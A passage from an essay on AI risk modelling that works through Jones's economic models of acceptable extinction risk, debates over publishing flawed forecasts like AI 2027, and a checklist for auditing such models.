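where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the average American, v is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. It rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and gain less from extra money.

If δ is 1%, then g/δ is 10, and people should stop using the AI when v reaches 10. A parameter γ sets the curvature and therefore how soon that happens:

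- **γ = 1 (logarithmic utility):** v rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. This takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.
- **γ = 2:** v is 7c − 1, with today's consumption set to 1, and it reaches 10 when c is 1.57. People use the AI for 4.5 years and accept a total risk of 4%.
- **γ = 3:** they stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of about 2%.

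γ is a parameter, but moving it across 1 changes the kind of result, as moving b across zero did in the growth equation. When γ is above 1, utility can't exceed a fixed ceiling, even if consumption is infinite.

If δ is 2%, however, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v of 6, so people should not use the AI at all, whichever of the three curves is right. The same holds for any δ above about 1.7%, but below that level the curvature matters a great deal. Jones calls his two values of δ "completely made up", so they don't show whether the actual δ is above or below that level.

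His second model removes the need to guess δ. It treats the risk as a one-time gamble taken when people adopt the AI, and calculates the highest probability of extinction worth accepting. Without AI, consumption in the model grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
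| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk if γ is 2 or 3, but it would justify any risk short of certain extinction if γ is 1 or below. Jones finds the second result unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. Rejecting a growth curve because of its conclusion would be poor practice, but it is more reasonable to reject a utility function for that reason. A utility function should describe what people value, so a conclusion that hardly anyone can accept counts against it.

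The large exception is AI that also lowers mortality. Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2, because longer lives don't lose value the way extra consumption does. A separate calculation shows that most of the 29% comes from longer life alone. With Jones's discount rate of 1% (net of births), the future is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of life at today's value if mortality is 1%, and 1/0.015, or about 67 years, if mortality is 0.5%. A 25% risk of extinction exactly cancels that gain, whatever the value of γ.

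Giving the future more weight has opposite effects depending on whether mortality falls. Jones lowered the discount rate to −0.45% in the scenario with infinite consumption. With γ at 2 and no change in mortality, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. With mortality halved, it rose from 30% to 91%.

These figures compare adopting the AI now with never adopting it. Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. If we count only years of life, as in the calculation above, adopting the AI now at a 20% risk is worth 53 years, compared with 50 without it. Waiting ten years and then adopting it at a 10% risk is worth 58. Leaving out a policy can therefore matter as much as the curvature, and the high figures in the table aren't a reason to hurry if waiting would make AI safer.

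Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many would disagree and accept less risk of extinction. Touzet and colleagues leave such questions to policymakers. In one arrangement they describe, developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with a risk level that society has set in advance.

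### Whether to publish models with weak evidence

People who agree about a model's flaws can still disagree about whether anyone should publicise it. titotal's critique of the AI 2027 forecast ended by warning against basing major life decisions on the forecast. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, praises the technical critique but says titotal is far too confident in this conclusion.

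Precise numbers can be mistaken for established results. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sensitivity auditing* that larger models carry more authority and discourage criticism. A correction may also come too late. *When All Models Are Wrong*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, who reported that public debt above 90% of yearly output was unsafe for a country. Other researchers later traced the finding to a coding error, but by then the figure had shaped the debate over government spending cuts.

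Calling a model illustrative doesn't fully answer this worry. In 1982, while the British fleet was still at sea, sceptics at RAND challenged the combat modellers there to predict the Falklands War. The modellers declined, saying their simulations offered insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the predictions. One answer is that a simulation can still help a commander decide which ships to send, if the same choice works across many possible battles. Someone who defends a takeoff model this way should be able to name a decision it improves.

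Those in favour of publishing explicit models argue that verbal forecasts also rest on assumptions, but leave them unstated. Outsiders could find the bug in the AI 2027 model because its code was public. They could also run the model backwards to check whether it fit 2022, which isn't possible with a hunch. Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, arguing that posting a wrong answer at length attracts thoughtful criticism, which the modeller can use to improve the model. Explicit models can also help opponents find common ground. In a dispute over how to decommission oil platforms off Santa Barbara, a shared model focused the discussion on specific assumptions, and 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan. But people can measure much more about oil platforms than about future AI, so a model of AI may only clarify the disagreement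 without resolving it.

Defenders also point out, as the AI 2027 forecasters did, that everyone has to act on some view of when AI will arrive. This is a good argument for having some forecast, but it doesn't justify giving a particular model more weight than its evidence supports.

Some critics don't object to publication, but want the assumptions that constrain the result at the front of the write-up instead of in an appendix. One of the AI 2027 forecasters strongly sympathised with the concern that pages of numbers might intimidate readers, but denied that the group's takeoff model assumes an intelligence explosion, since many of its runs don't contain one and users can enter values that make one unlikely. That is a fair reply about the parameters, but sceptics who reject the model's equations can't express their view by entering different values.

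There is a stronger case for publishing equations and code than for promoting a headline date. Critics need the equations to find mistakes, while most people will remember and act on the date.

### What the workshop asked for, and what to disclose

Jackson and colleagues based their 2026 paper partly on a workshop with 22 experts. They recommend using several models and independent evaluators, and they say no organisation should audit a model it helped build. They also want developers to disclose assumptions and evidence in a structured form, with legal protection for people who report risks in good faith. Modellers should record the evidence behind each assumption and revise the model when that evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. Where nobody can test a whole model, randomised trials can test parts of it, such as how much an AI helps novice hackers.

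Workshop participants also suggested that a model's structure may often be more useful to share than its parameter values, which can be sensitive. For models of cyberattacks or biological weapons, the paper supports publishing general findings and sharing the details with trusted technical bodies. Takeoff models rarely contain anything that would help an attacker, so modelers have less reason to withhold details.

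Andrea Saltelli and his colleagues developed sensitivity auditing, a checklist for this stage. Its seven rules cover the whole modelling process, including who benefits from the model and whether the modeller has exaggerated or hidden uncertainty. Issues in Science and Technology compares it to a tax audit because it comes after the technical work and holds the modellers to account. The list below adapts those rules to AI risk models and adds some of the workshop's requests and checks from earlier sections.

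1. Say which decision the model should inform, who paid for it and who would benefit from the result.
2. Put the structural assumptions behind the main conclusion in the opening summary.
3. Label every input as measured, carried over, judged or fixed by form, and give the evidence for it.
4. Show the result for each plausible structure separately. If there is also an average, state the weights and who chose them.
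5. Vary the inputs and the equations together before publication, and report which conclusions change. Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change added its sensitivity analysis only after Nordhaus had attacked its discounting, which made the choice look harder to defend.
6. Give results no more precisely than the uncertainty allows. Lo Piano and colleagues make this point about international school tests, where a country's rank might honestly be "between five and twenty".
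7. Publish the code, parameter values and version number. If some details are dangerous, give them to an independent auditor.
8. List what the model leaves out, including policies it doesn't consider and people who would lose from the ones it favours.
9. Name in advance the observations that would count against the structure, with dates where possible.
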